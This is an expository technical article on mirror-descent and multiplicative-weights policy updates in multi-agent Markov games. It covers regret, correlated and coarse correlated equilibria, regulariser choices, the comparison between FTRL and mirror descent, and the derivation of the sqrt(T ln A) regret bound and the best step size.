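# Mirror-descent policy updates in multi-agent Markov games: regret bounds and the choice of step size

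## What are Markov games, regret and the equilibria that learning can reach?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several learners that act in a shared environment, receive rewards that depend on all their actions, and adjust their behaviour from experience. Its standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Michael Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. Multi-agent learning played a large part in the programs that approach or surpass strong humans at Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

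Each learner follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions in every situation. Mirror descent is a common way to improve a policy. After each round, it shifts probability towards the actions that gave higher rewards, while penalising distance from the previous policy. The step size η sets how far each update moves the policy. Judging a choice of η requires a measure of how well each learner has done, called regret, and a description of where the learners' joint behaviour could settle, called an equilibrium.

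### The game

An episode of a Markov game lasts H steps and always starts from the same state $s_1$. At each step h, all m players see which of S states the game is in. They then choose actions simultaneously, each player i from its own set of at most A actions. The current state s and the joint action **a** determine each player's reward $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)$, which is between 0 and 1, and the probability $P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ of each possible next state s'. The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers cooperative, competitive and mixed games.

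A policy $\pi_{i,h}(\cdot\mid s)$ that depends only on the current state and step is a Markov policy. A joint policy is a product policy if the players randomise independently, and correlated if they can condition on a common random signal.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions at every state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of that size to show why methods that tabulate joint actions are impractical. This is a good reason to let each player learn over its own A actions and treat the other players as part of the environment.

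A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game, which the players can repeat for T rounds. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, while player 2 earns 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The two rewards always add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

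Matching pennies can be extended to a two-step game with several states. In the start state, both players show a coin and neither earns a reward. If the coins match, the game moves to an "open" state, where the players play matching pennies for the usual rewards. If the coins differ, it moves to a "closed" state, where player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns 1 whatever they do.

### Values, and a decision problem that keeps moving

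The value function V is the total reward a player can expect from some point to the end of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=h}^{H} r_{i,k}(s_k,\mathbf a_k)\,\Big|\, s_h=s\Big].$$

At the first step it lies between 0 and H. $Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)$ is the same expectation with player i's action at step h set to a, while the other players draw their actions from their policies and everyone follows π afterwards. Some texts, including *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), define Q on joint actions instead. Averaging that version over the other players' actions gives the one here.

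Now freeze the opponents' policies. Player i's expected reward for an action then depends only on the state and that action, and so do the probabilities of the next state. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, the single-agent problem of standard reinforcement learning, and player i can solve it by working backwards from the last step:

$$V^{\star}_{i,h}(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a,\mathbf a_{-i})+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,\mathbf a_{-i})\,V^{\star}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

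Here $\mathbf a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions, and $V^\star_{i,H+1}=0$. A policy that attains these maxima is a best response.

But opponents who learn change their policies. In the two-step game, suppose player 2 shows heads in the start state with probability 0.9 and tosses a fair coin in the open state. For player 1, heads at the start is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and tails is worth 0.05. If player 2 cuts the 0.9 to 0.1 before the next episode, the two values swap. A change at a later step also affects the values at the start. If player 2 keeps the 0.9 but both players always show heads in the open state, heads at the start is worth 0.9.

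Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, treat each agent's learning problem as a sequence of single-agent problems, one per episode, and show that how much the opponents' policies change limits how much these problems differ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, criticizes researchers for often justifying single-agent algorithms in multi-agent settings as if the opponents were part of a fixed environment. This justification holds only if the opponents' policies stay fixed, so it fails when all agents learn at once.

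### Regret

Since the target moves, "find the optimal policy" is not a well-posed goal, and theorists compare a player with its own alternatives in hindsight. If the players used joint policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ over T episodes, the external regret of player i is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{\pi'}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\pi'\times\pi^t_{-i}}(s_1)-V_{i,1}^{\pi^t}(s_1)\Big),$$

where $\pi'\times\pi^t_{-i}$ means that player i uses π′ and the others do what they did in episode t. The maximum runs over single policies that player i could have used throughout. In a matrix game this is just the total payoff of the best single action minus the payoff the player earned. An algorithm is no-regret if this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero.

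Suppose player 2 shows heads in 60 out of 100 rounds of matching pennies and player 1 matches 50 times. Always showing heads would have matched 60 times, so player 1's regret is 10 matches. This calculation holds player 2's moves fixed, although a real opponent might have noticed player 1 always showing heads and stopped showing heads.

Swap regret compares the player with every rule of the form "whenever you played a, play φ(a) instead", where φ may also depend on the state in a Markov game. It is never smaller than external regret, because "always play a" is one of these rules. Suppose player 2 alternates heads and tails for 100 rounds, while player 1 alternates in the opposite order and loses every round. A constant action would have won 50 rounds, so player 1's external regret is 50. Swapping heads for tails and tails for heads would have won all 100, so the swap regret is 100. *From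 External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to convert any algorithm with low external regret into one with low internal regret, which measures the gain from replacing one particular action with another. With A actions, swap regret is at most A times internal regret.

### Three equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Formally, it is a product policy π under which every player's value equals the value of its best response to the others. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

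The other two notions involve a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player gains by deviating after hearing its recommendation. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player gains by committing to a fixed alternative before hearing it. All three notions have approximate versions, in which a deviation may gain up to ε. In both Markov games and matrix games, every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE.

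With only two actions per player, CE and CCE coincide, because committing to heads changes a player's action only when the recommendation was tails. They differ in rock-paper-scissors. If a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and the mediator draws uniformly from the six outcomes that are not ties, each player earns ½ on average. Committing to any action in advance also earns ½, because the opponent's action is uniform, so this distribution is a CCE. But a player told "rock" knows that the opponent holds paper or scissors with equal probability, and switching to scissors earns ¾, so it is not a CE. Garrido-Merchán warns that no-regret self-play is often said to reach a CE when it reaches only a CCE.

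### Why low regret leads to a CCE

Average play is the mixture of everything the players have done: draw one episode t uniformly from 1 to T, then have all players use their policies from that episode. Call it $\bar\sigma$. The value of a random draw is the average of the values, so for every player i and every alternative π′,

$$V_{i,1}^{\pi'\times\bar\sigma_{-i}}(s_1)-V_{i,1}^{\bar\sigma}(s_1)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\pi'\times\pi^t_{-i}}(s_1)-V_{i,1}^{\pi^t}(s_1)\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T}.$$

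If every player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing to π′, which is the definition of an ε-CCE. The converse also holds, because a player's regret is the gain from the best π′. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) therefore treat a no-regret sequence and a CCE made from a list of product policies as the same object in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*.

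Average play can be correlated without a mediator because the learners share the same draw of t. They randomise independently in each episode, but if both leaned towards heads early and tails later, then under average play one player's heads is evidence that the other plays heads too.

Regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ gives a CCE with error of order $T^{\alpha-1}$, as *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes for matrix games. With a √T regret bound, halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. If a swap rule replaces π′, the same averaging turns low swap regret into an approximate CE. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) combines both results into the statement that if regret against a chosen set of deviations is low, average play approaches the equilibria that those deviations cannot improve on.

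Two-player zero-sum games allow more. In a matrix game let u(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff, let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' averaged strategies, and let $\bar u$ be the average payoff that player 1 actually earned. Low regret for player 1 means $\max_x u(x,\bar y)\le\bar u+\varepsilon$. For player 2, who wants u small, it means $\bar u\le\min_y u(\bar x,y)+\varepsilon$. Adding the two cancels $\bar u$ and leaves

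$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le 2\varepsilon.$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between those two extremes, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy, and the averaged strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which extends tree search to games with simultaneous moves, relies on the same bound. The players need no shared random draw, because each can average its own past strategies. The argument also holds for zero-sum Markov games if each player draws a whole policy from its past ones at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Averaging the action probabilities separately at each state generally produces a different policy.

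In matching pennies, average play can equal the Nash equilibrium even when no single round is an equilibrium. Suppose play repeats the cycle heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads. Each player wins half the rounds, and no constant action would have done better. Each player also shows heads half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but in every round the loser would have won by showing the other side.

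The cancellation occurs because one player maximizes the same u that the other minimizes, and general-sum games have no similar structure. Computing a Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard even with two players. An equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, so the realistic goals are CCE and CE.

### What the learner sees, whom it faces, what it is compared with

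Under full feedback, a player learns the payoff of every action it could have taken, while under bandit feedback it learns only the payoff of the action it took. For Markov games, Erez and colleagues define full feedback as the exact Q-value of every state and action. In their harder setting, a player observes only the losses along the path it visited, and they add an assumption that keeps every state reachable. Mao and Basar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, restrict information further. A player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards, and does not know how many other players there are.

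Some regret guarantees hold against any opponent, including one that plays whatever hurts the learner most. In matrix games, several standard algorithms achieve regret of order √T against such opponents, and Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) note in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In self-play, every player runs the same algorithm, so the opponents' behaviour is partly predictable. This permits smaller regret, but the guarantee no longer holds if any player does something else. The CCE argument requires only that regret was low in the rounds actually played, so a self-play guarantee is enough.

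The last choice in defining regret is whether the alternative policies π′ can depend only on the current state or on the whole episode so far. Memory doesn't help against a single fixed Markov policy, because there is always a best response that depends only on the state. It can help a lot against average play, as Foster and colleagues show with a game of two steps and two actions. Player 1 earns ½ at the first step if player 2 chooses action 1, and ½ at the second step if the two players' actions match. Player 2 chooses at random at the first step and repeats that action at the second, which amounts to playing "always 1" in half the episodes and "always 2" in the other half. Every state-only policy earns player 1 exactly ½ per episode on average. A policy that remembers the first reward can use it to infer player 2's action and match it at the second step, which raises the average to ¾.

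A learner stuck at ½ in that game therefore has zero regret against state-only alternatives and regret of T/4 against alternatives with memory. Erez and colleagues prove their bounds for regret against state-only alternatives, while Foster and colleagues state their impossibility results for regret against alternatives with memory. Foster and colleagues do not think there is a definitive answer about which set of alternatives is right, but they note that applied work commonly uses policies with memory.

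## How does a mirror-descent policy update work?

Under full feedback, after each round the learner receives a vector Q of the payoffs of its actions (in a Markov game, the Q-values at a given state). The expected payoff of a policy x is ⟨Q, x⟩ = Σ Q(a)x(a), and the learner wants a new policy with a higher expected payoff than its current one.

Maximising ⟨Q, x⟩ on its own works badly. The expression is linear in x, so the maximum puts all the probability on the action that would have had the highest payoff in the last round. In matching pennies, an opponent who notices this can win every round. Payoffs change from round to round, so the update shouldn't depend too heavily on the latest ones (*Online Learning*, 2019). Mirror descent therefore penalises the learner for moving away from its current policy. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proposed the method in 1983 for convex optimisation.

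### The charge for moving

The charge is a Bregman divergence, which Lev Bregman introduced in 1967. It starts from a strictly convex function ψ, the regulariser. To compare a policy x with a policy y, draw the tangent to ψ at y and measure how far ψ lies above that tangent at x:

$$D(x,y)=\psi(x)-\psi(y)-\langle\nabla\psi(y),\,x-y\rangle.$$

A strictly convex function lies above its tangents, so D is positive unless x = y, when it is zero. With ψ(x) = ½Σx(a)², the divergence is half the ordinary squared distance. With negative entropy, ψ(x) = Σ x(a) ln x(a), the slope of ψ at y is ln y(a) + 1 for each action, and the definition gives

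$$D(x,y)=\sum_a\Big(x(a)\ln\frac{x(a)}{y(a)}-x(a)+y(a)\Big)=\sum_a x(a)\ln\frac{x(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The last two terms cancel because both policies sum to 1. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

A Bregman divergence usually depends on the direction of the move. The KL divergence is 0.51 for a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.37 for the reverse move. For small moves, each action contributes about half the squared change in its probability times the curvature of ψ at the current probability. The curvature of negative entropy at probability p is 1/p, so the same small change in an action's probability contributes 50 times as much to the divergence at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

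### The update and its closed form

Let p be the current policy. The mirror-descent update is

$$x^{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{x}\ \Big\{\langle Q,x\rangle-\frac1\eta D(x,p)\Big\},$$

where x ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. A small η makes movement expensive, and a large η makes it cheap. Many texts write the same update with losses, which they minimise. In a Markov game, each player runs a separate copy at every state and step.

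For negative entropy, a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint Σx(a) = 1 solves the problem exactly. The Lagrangian is

$$\sum_a Q(a)x(a)-\frac1\eta\sum_a x(a)\ln\frac{x(a)}{p(a)}+\mu\Big(1-\sum_a x(a)\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to x(a) to zero gives

$$Q(a)-\frac1\eta\Big(\ln\frac{x(a)}{p(a)}+1\Big)-\mu=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
x(a)=p(a)\,e^{\eta Q(a)}\,e^{-1-\eta\mu}.$$

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1:

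$$x^{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\eta Q(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\eta Q(b)}}.$$

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. The exponential is always positive, so the update never makes a probability negative. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so learners normally start from the uniform policy.

The word "mirror" refers to how the update uses the gradient of ψ to map the probabilities to another space (here, by taking their logarithms), adds ηQ there, and maps the result back to a probability distribution.

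In learning theory, this rule is called Hedge, multiplicative weights or exponentiated gradient. *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2013) derives multiplicative weights from mirror descent by choosing the entropy regulariser, as above. In reinforcement learning, the same rule is the tabular natural policy gradient. When a policy stores one softmax score per state and action, a natural-gradient step multiplies its probabilities by the same exponentials, up to a constant factor in the exponent that the step size can absorb.

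### One update in numbers

Suppose a learner plays three actions with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the actions' payoffs are (0, 0.5, 1). The current policy earns 0.25 on average.

With η = 0.1, the update multiplies the probabilities by 1, 1.051 and 1.105. After normalising, the new policy is (0.585, 0.307, 0.108), which would have earned 0.261. With η = 5, the multipliers are 1, 12.2 and 148.4, and the new policy is (0.031, 0.191, 0.777), which would have earned 0.873.

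Neither learner moves all its probability to the third action, because the objective penalizes that move by its KL divergence, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, divided by η. With η = 5 the penalty is 2.30/5 = 0.46, so the move scores 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which is better than the 0.25 for keeping the current policy but worse than the 0.59 for the update. With η = 0.1 the penalty is 23, and the move scores −22.

If the payoffs reverse to (1, 0.5, 0) in the next round, the learner with the small step earns 0.739 and the learner with the large step earns 0.127. The large step would have earned more if the payoffs had stayed the same. The regret bound in the next section balances the risk of adapting too slowly against the risk of overreacting to one round's payoffs.

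A second update on the reversed payoffs returns both learners exactly to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each action has now collected a total payoff of 1, and with a fixed η the entropy update depends only on these totals and the starting policy:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ x_1(a)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}Q_s(a)\Big).$$

### What different regularisers do near zero probability

Other regularisers give other updates, and they differ most in how they treat actions that have become rare. Many of them are sums of the form Σ f(x(a)), with the same function f for each action. For these, the Lagrange-multiplier argument gives

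$$f'\big(x^{\text{new}}(a)\big)=f'\big(p(a)\big)+\eta Q(a)-c$$

for every action that keeps a positive probability, where c is one number shared by all actions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Mirror Descent*, derive a general version of this equation and find the shared number numerically, so that they can try regularisers with no closed-form update.

In the equation, the choice of ψ determines which function of the probability x(a) the update adds ηQ to. With squared distance, the update adds ηQ to x(a) itself, and with negative entropy, to ln x(a). With the log barrier, ψ(x) = −Σ ln x(a), it adds ηQ to −1/x(a). Tsallis entropy is a family of regularizers that replace the logarithm with a power of x(a). The most common member uses the square root, ψ(x) = −2Σ√x(a), and its update adds ηQ to −1/√x(a).

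A test with two actions shows the differences. Both actions start at probability ½, with η = 0.5. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0 for 100 rounds, and then the rewards are swapped.

| Regulariser | ψ(x) | Largest divergence between two policies | Losing action's probability after 100 rounds | Rounds to get back to ½ after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | ½Σx² | 1 | 0 (from round 2) | 2 |
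| Smoothed entropy, λ = 1/A | Σ(x+λ) ln(x+λ) | at most 2 ln(A+1) | 0 (from round 3) | 3 |
| Negative entropy | Σx ln x | unbounded | 2 × 10⁻²² | 100 |
| Tsallis entropy (square root) | −2Σ√x | unbounded | 0.0004 | 100 |
| Log barrier | −Σ ln x | unbounded | 0.02 | 100 |

With negative entropy, a losing action's probability shrinks exponentially with its accumulated losses. With Tsallis entropy it shrinks like one over the square of those losses, and with the log barrier like one over the losses. Under bandit feedback, a learner usually estimates an action's payoff by dividing what it observed by the action's probability, so the estimates vary widely when that probability is tiny. Tsallis entropy and the log barrier are popular in this setting because they keep the probabilities of rare actions larger.

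With squared distance, the slope of ψ is finite at zero, so the update can set a probability to exactly zero and raise it again later. The update adds ηQ to the policy and projects the result back onto the probability distributions. In the three-action example, any η of 2.4 or more moves the learner to the third action in a single update. Squared distance recovers fastest in this test, but its worst-case regret grows with √A, while that of negative entropy grows with √(log A).

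The smoothed entropy tries to get the best of both. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* uses it in the form in the table, adding a constant λ to every probability before taking logarithms. Its divergence is

$$D(x,y)=\sum_a (x(a)+\lambda)\ln\frac{x(a)+\lambda}{y(a)+\lambda}.$$

The denominator never falls below λ, so the divergence stays finite even when y gives an action zero probability. With λ = 1/A, it never exceeds 2 ln(A+1), which is 4.8 for ten actions. KL divergence is unbounded. If the current policy gives an action probability 10⁻²², the KL divergence from it to a policy that always plays that action is about 50. The bound of 2 ln(A+1) holds for every pair of policies, so the learner can compare itself with any alternative, including one that always plays a single action. This matters in Markov games, where the weight that a comparison gives to each state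 changes between episodes.

### Two things called entropy regularisation

Papers on learning in games use "entropy regularisation" for two different things.

The KL penalty, which comes from using negative entropy as the regulariser, applies only to changes in the policy. It is zero when the policy stays the same, because D(p, p) = 0, and it does not alter the game's payoffs, which are still Q. If the payoffs stay at (0, 0.5, 1) forever, the probability of the third action approaches 1, whatever the step size η. At a Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses has the same expected payoff, so the multipliers cancel and the update does not change the policy.

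The other is an entropy bonus, which adds a reward for randomness to the objective. The entropy of a policy, −Σx(a) ln x(a), is 0 when the policy always plays one action and reaches its maximum of ln A when the policy is uniform. With a bonus of weight τ, the learner wants a high value of

$$\langle Q,x\rangle-\tau\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a).$$

The slope of the bonus at the current policy is −τ(ln p(a) + 1). The constant part is the same for every action and cancels in the normalisation, so the learner acts as if action a paid Q(a) − τ ln p(a), with a larger supplement for rarer actions. Putting this into the closed form gives

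$$x^{\text{new}}(a)\ \propto\ p(a)\,e^{\eta(Q(a)-\tau\ln p(a))}=p(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta Q(a)}.$$

Some algorithms keep the exact bonus in the maximisation instead of using its slope. The resulting update has the same form, with η/(1+ητ) in place of η.

For ητ between 0 and 1, the power 1 − ητ pulls the policy towards uniform at every step. If the payoffs never change, the policy settles where this pull balances the payoffs, at x(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ). With payoffs (0, 0.5, 1) and τ = 0.5, this is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), which earns 0.79 on average, while the best action earns 1. Changing η affects how quickly the policy settles but not where, so getting closer to the best action requires a smaller τ.

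The bonus therefore changes the game, and the equilibria of the new game are in general only approximate equilibria of the original one. In a Markov game it also changes the values of earlier states, because a player's Q-values include the bonuses it expects to collect later. Researchers accept this because the bonus can make the current policies converge where they would otherwise cycle.

The two meanings are linked because the KL divergence from a policy x to the uniform policy equals ln A minus the entropy of x, so penalizing distance from uniform is the same as rewarding entropy. Li and colleagues use an update that penalizes distance from several past policies at once. If one of those is a uniform starting policy, the penalty for moving away from it acts as an entropy bonus.

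### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Mirror descent remembers only its current policy. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) goes back to the full history in every round and chooses the policy that would have done best so far, less a single charge from the regulariser:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\Big\{\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle Q_s,x\rangle-\psi(x)\Big\}.$$

The learner needs only a running total of each action's payoffs. For linear payoffs, the method is the same as Yurii Nesterov's dual averaging. *Convex Optimization* (2014) also calls dual averaging "lazy mirror descent" because it maps the total back to a policy only when one is needed.

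With negative entropy, the same Lagrange calculation gives the FTRL policy x(a) ∝ exp(η ΣQ(a)). Mirror descent produces the same policy from a uniform start when η is fixed. This agreement depends on the probabilities never reaching zero. With squared distance, the two methods' policies can differ even when η is fixed. In the two-action test, mirror descent returned to ½ in two rounds because its projection discarded all the losses that accumulated after the probability reached zero. FTRL took 100 rounds because it keeps those losses in its running total.

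The two methods also part when η changes over time, and learners often shrink η because they don't know in advance how many rounds they will play. From a uniform start with negative entropy, mirror descent now plays

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t}\eta_s Q_s(a)\Big),$$

while FTRL plays

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\eta_{t+1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}Q_s(a)\Big).$$

Mirror descent weights each round's payoff by that round's step size η, so early rounds count more than late ones if η shrinks over time. FTRL weights all rounds equally.

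The difference can greatly increase regret. Suppose there are two actions and η = 1/√t. Action 1 gives reward 1 and action 2 gives reward 0 for the first 10,000 rounds, and then they swap. The step sizes of the first n rounds add up to about 2√n, which is 200 at the swap. The later step sizes must add up to another 200 before mirror descent prefers action 2, which happens around round 40,000. By then, always playing action 2 would have given a total reward of 30,000, while mirror descent has received about 10,300. FTRL with the same step sizes switches to action 2 around round 20,000 and receives about 30,000. The same construction works at any length, so the regret of mirror descent grows in proportion to T.

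In *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) connect this failure, which Francesco Orabona and Dávid Pál proved in 2018, to the unbounded KL divergence. The uniform policy is within ln A of every other policy, but a learner that drifts away from it can end up arbitrarily far from the action it will need later. With a shrinking step size, the learner can then take too long to return.

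Their repair, which they call stabilisation, mixes a little of the starting policy into every update. In one version the mixing happens among the logarithms of the probabilities, and from a uniform start this gives

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \Big(x_t(a)\,e^{\eta_t Q_t(a)}\Big)^{\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t}.$$

Fang and colleagues prove that this version plays exactly the same policies as dual averaging on the probability simplex, even when η changes. It is also the entropy-bonus update from above, with step size η_{t+1} and τ = 1/η_{t+1} − 1/η_t. With η_t = 1/√t, τ is about 1/(2√t), which is 0.005 at round 10,000. As τ falls towards zero, the pull towards the uniform policy fades and the learner ends up playing the original game.

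## Why does regret grow like √(T log A), and how does that fix the step size?

In the three-action example, the learner with the large step did better when the payoffs stayed the same and worse when they reversed, so which step is better depends on the payoff sequence. The usual method is to find, for each η, the most regret that any payoff sequence can cause, and then choose the η with the smallest worst case.

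Consider one learner with A actions in a matrix game. In round t it plays a policy $x_t$ and then sees the payoff vector $Q_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The opponent can choose these payoffs arbitrarily, even knowing $x_t$, but it must not know which action the learner will draw from $x_t$. *Online Learning* explains this restriction with a two-action example. An opponent that knows the draw can assign a payoff of 0 to the chosen action and 1 to the other in every round. Over T rounds, the learner then earns nothing, while one of the two actions would have earned at least T/2.

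### The proof

The proof compares the learner with any fixed policy u and tracks the KL divergence $D(u,x_t)$, which measures how far the learner is from u. Whenever u earns more than the learner, the update moves the learner towards u, apart from a small error. The divergence starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much the learner can lose to u in total.

Write the update as $x_{t+1}(a)=x_t(a)\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}/Z_t$, where $Z_t=\sum_b x_t(b)\,e^{\eta Q_t(b)}$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Over one round the divergence changes by

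$$D(u,x_{t+1})-D(u,x_t)=\sum_a u(a)\ln\frac{x_t(a)}{x_{t+1}(a)}=\ln Z_t-\eta\langle Q_t,u\rangle.$$

Hoeffding's lemma bounds $\ln Z_t$. For a random number X between 0 and 1, it states that

$$\ln \mathbb E\,e^{\eta X}\le \eta\,\mathbb E X+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

As a function of η, the left side is 0 at η = 0, and its slope there is the mean of X. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution. This variance is at most ¼ because X lies between 0 and 1. By Taylor's theorem, the left side therefore exceeds its linear part by at most η²/2 × ¼ = η²/8.

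Let X be the payoff of an action drawn from $x_t$. Its mean is $\langle Q_t,x_t\rangle$, so the lemma gives $\ln Z_t\le\eta\langle Q_t,x_t\rangle+\eta^2/8$. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by η gives

$$\langle Q_t,u-x_t\rangle\le\frac{D(u,x_t)-D(u,x_{t+1})}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the learner's regret to u in round t. When we add up all T rounds, each divergence except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last one enters with a minus sign and we can drop it. For a uniform start, $D(u,x_1)$ equals ln A minus the entropy of u, which is at most ln A. This leaves

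$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The inequality holds for every u, including the best action in hindsight, which nobody knows until the end.

### What the two terms measure

The first term is the regret from starting far from the best action. If one action always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0, the learner's total regret is almost exactly ln A/η. With ten actions and η = 0.1, its regret reaches about 23 by the time it has moved nearly all its probability to the best action. If there is evidence beforehand about which action is good, the learner can start with more probability on that action. When the best action starts with probability ½ instead of 1/10, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 replaces ln 10 ≈ 2.30 in the first term.

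The second term comes from updating the policy. Each update maximises $\langle Q_t,x\rangle-D(x,x_t)/\eta$, and the maximum is $\ln Z_t/\eta$. The error in round t is therefore the amount by which the update improves this objective. In the earlier example with η = 5, the objective rose from 0.25 to 0.59, so the error was 0.34. With η = 0.1, the error was 0.006. The learner misses this improvement because it sees $Q_t$ one round too late. By Hoeffding's lemma, the error is at most η/8 per round, which is 0.625 for the large step and 0.0125 for the small one.

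The learner incurs this loss in full when payoffs keep reversing. Suppose half the actions have payoff 1 in odd rounds and the other half have payoff 1 in even rounds, so every action averages ½ per round. In odd rounds the learner's policy is uniform and it earns ½. It then shifts towards the actions that just had payoff 1, so in the next round it earns only 1/(1+e^η), or roughly ½ − η/4. The even round's payoffs return the policy to uniform, and the cycle repeats. The learner therefore loses about η/4 every two rounds, or η/8 per round.

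### The best fixed step

A larger η shrinks the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln A}{T}},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}}.$$

The two terms are equal at this step size. The result is standard. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) uses it for a learner that chooses among candidate interpretations of logical symbols, and takes the inequality from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook.

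With A = 10 and T = 10,000, the formula gives η ≈ 0.043 and a regret of at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. If every player's regret is this small, average play is a CCE with an error of about 0.011. When one action's reward is 1 higher than another's in a single round, its probability relative to the other rises by only 4.4%. It therefore takes about 50 such rounds for an action to become more likely than nine others combined, if those nine have equal rewards.

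A step ten times too large or ten times too small gives a bound of about 542. Nearly all of it comes from the movement term if the step is too large, and from the term for the distance from the start if the step is too small. A step that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises the bound by only 25%, to 134.

The formula minimises an upper bound on regret, which could be loose. To test this bound, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, build an opponent from the two examples above. It alternates payoffs between two halves of the actions for most of the game, then gives a payoff to only one action for the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret grows by about 48 in the first 9,000 rounds and about 54 in the last 1,000, for a total of 102 against a bound of 107. The ratio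 of regret to bound approaches 1 as T grows, so for an even number of actions the worst-case regret of the entropy update is √(T ln A/2) to leading order in T.

Changing the step size from round to round can't help much against this kind of opponent. Gravin and colleagues prove that when the opponent randomises the length of its final phase, the regret is at least two thirds as large for any schedule of step sizes, including random schedules.

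### Why the number of actions matters so little

Increasing the number of actions from ten to a million raises the bound only from 107 to 263, because A enters through its logarithm. With squared distance as the regulariser, the same argument gives a bound that grows roughly like √A. The starting distance is smaller, at most ½ for any A, but moving the policy can now add up to ηA/8 to the bound each round. The best bound this argument gives is then ½√((A−1)T).

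The difference comes from how each regulariser weighs the actions. With negative entropy, the error in each round is about η/2 times the variance of the payoffs under the current policy, so an action the learner almost never plays adds almost nothing. With squared distance, every action's payoff counts equally, however rarely the learner plays it. This weakens the bound only if many actions can have high payoffs at once. *Online Learning* notes that for some payoff structures squared distance can have the better bound, by a factor of up to √ln A, ignoring constants. This happens when only one action has a nonzero payoff in each round.

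No algorithm can avoid the √(T ln A) growth in the worst case. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the standard argument, in which a fair coin toss decides every payoff. Every learner then earns T/2 on average, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. But the best of the A actions in hindsight will usually have earned more than T/2 by chance. With 10,000 rounds, each action's total is roughly normal with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, and the best of ten such totals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected regret is therefore about 77 for any learner, so for any given learner at least one sequence of payoffs must cause that much.

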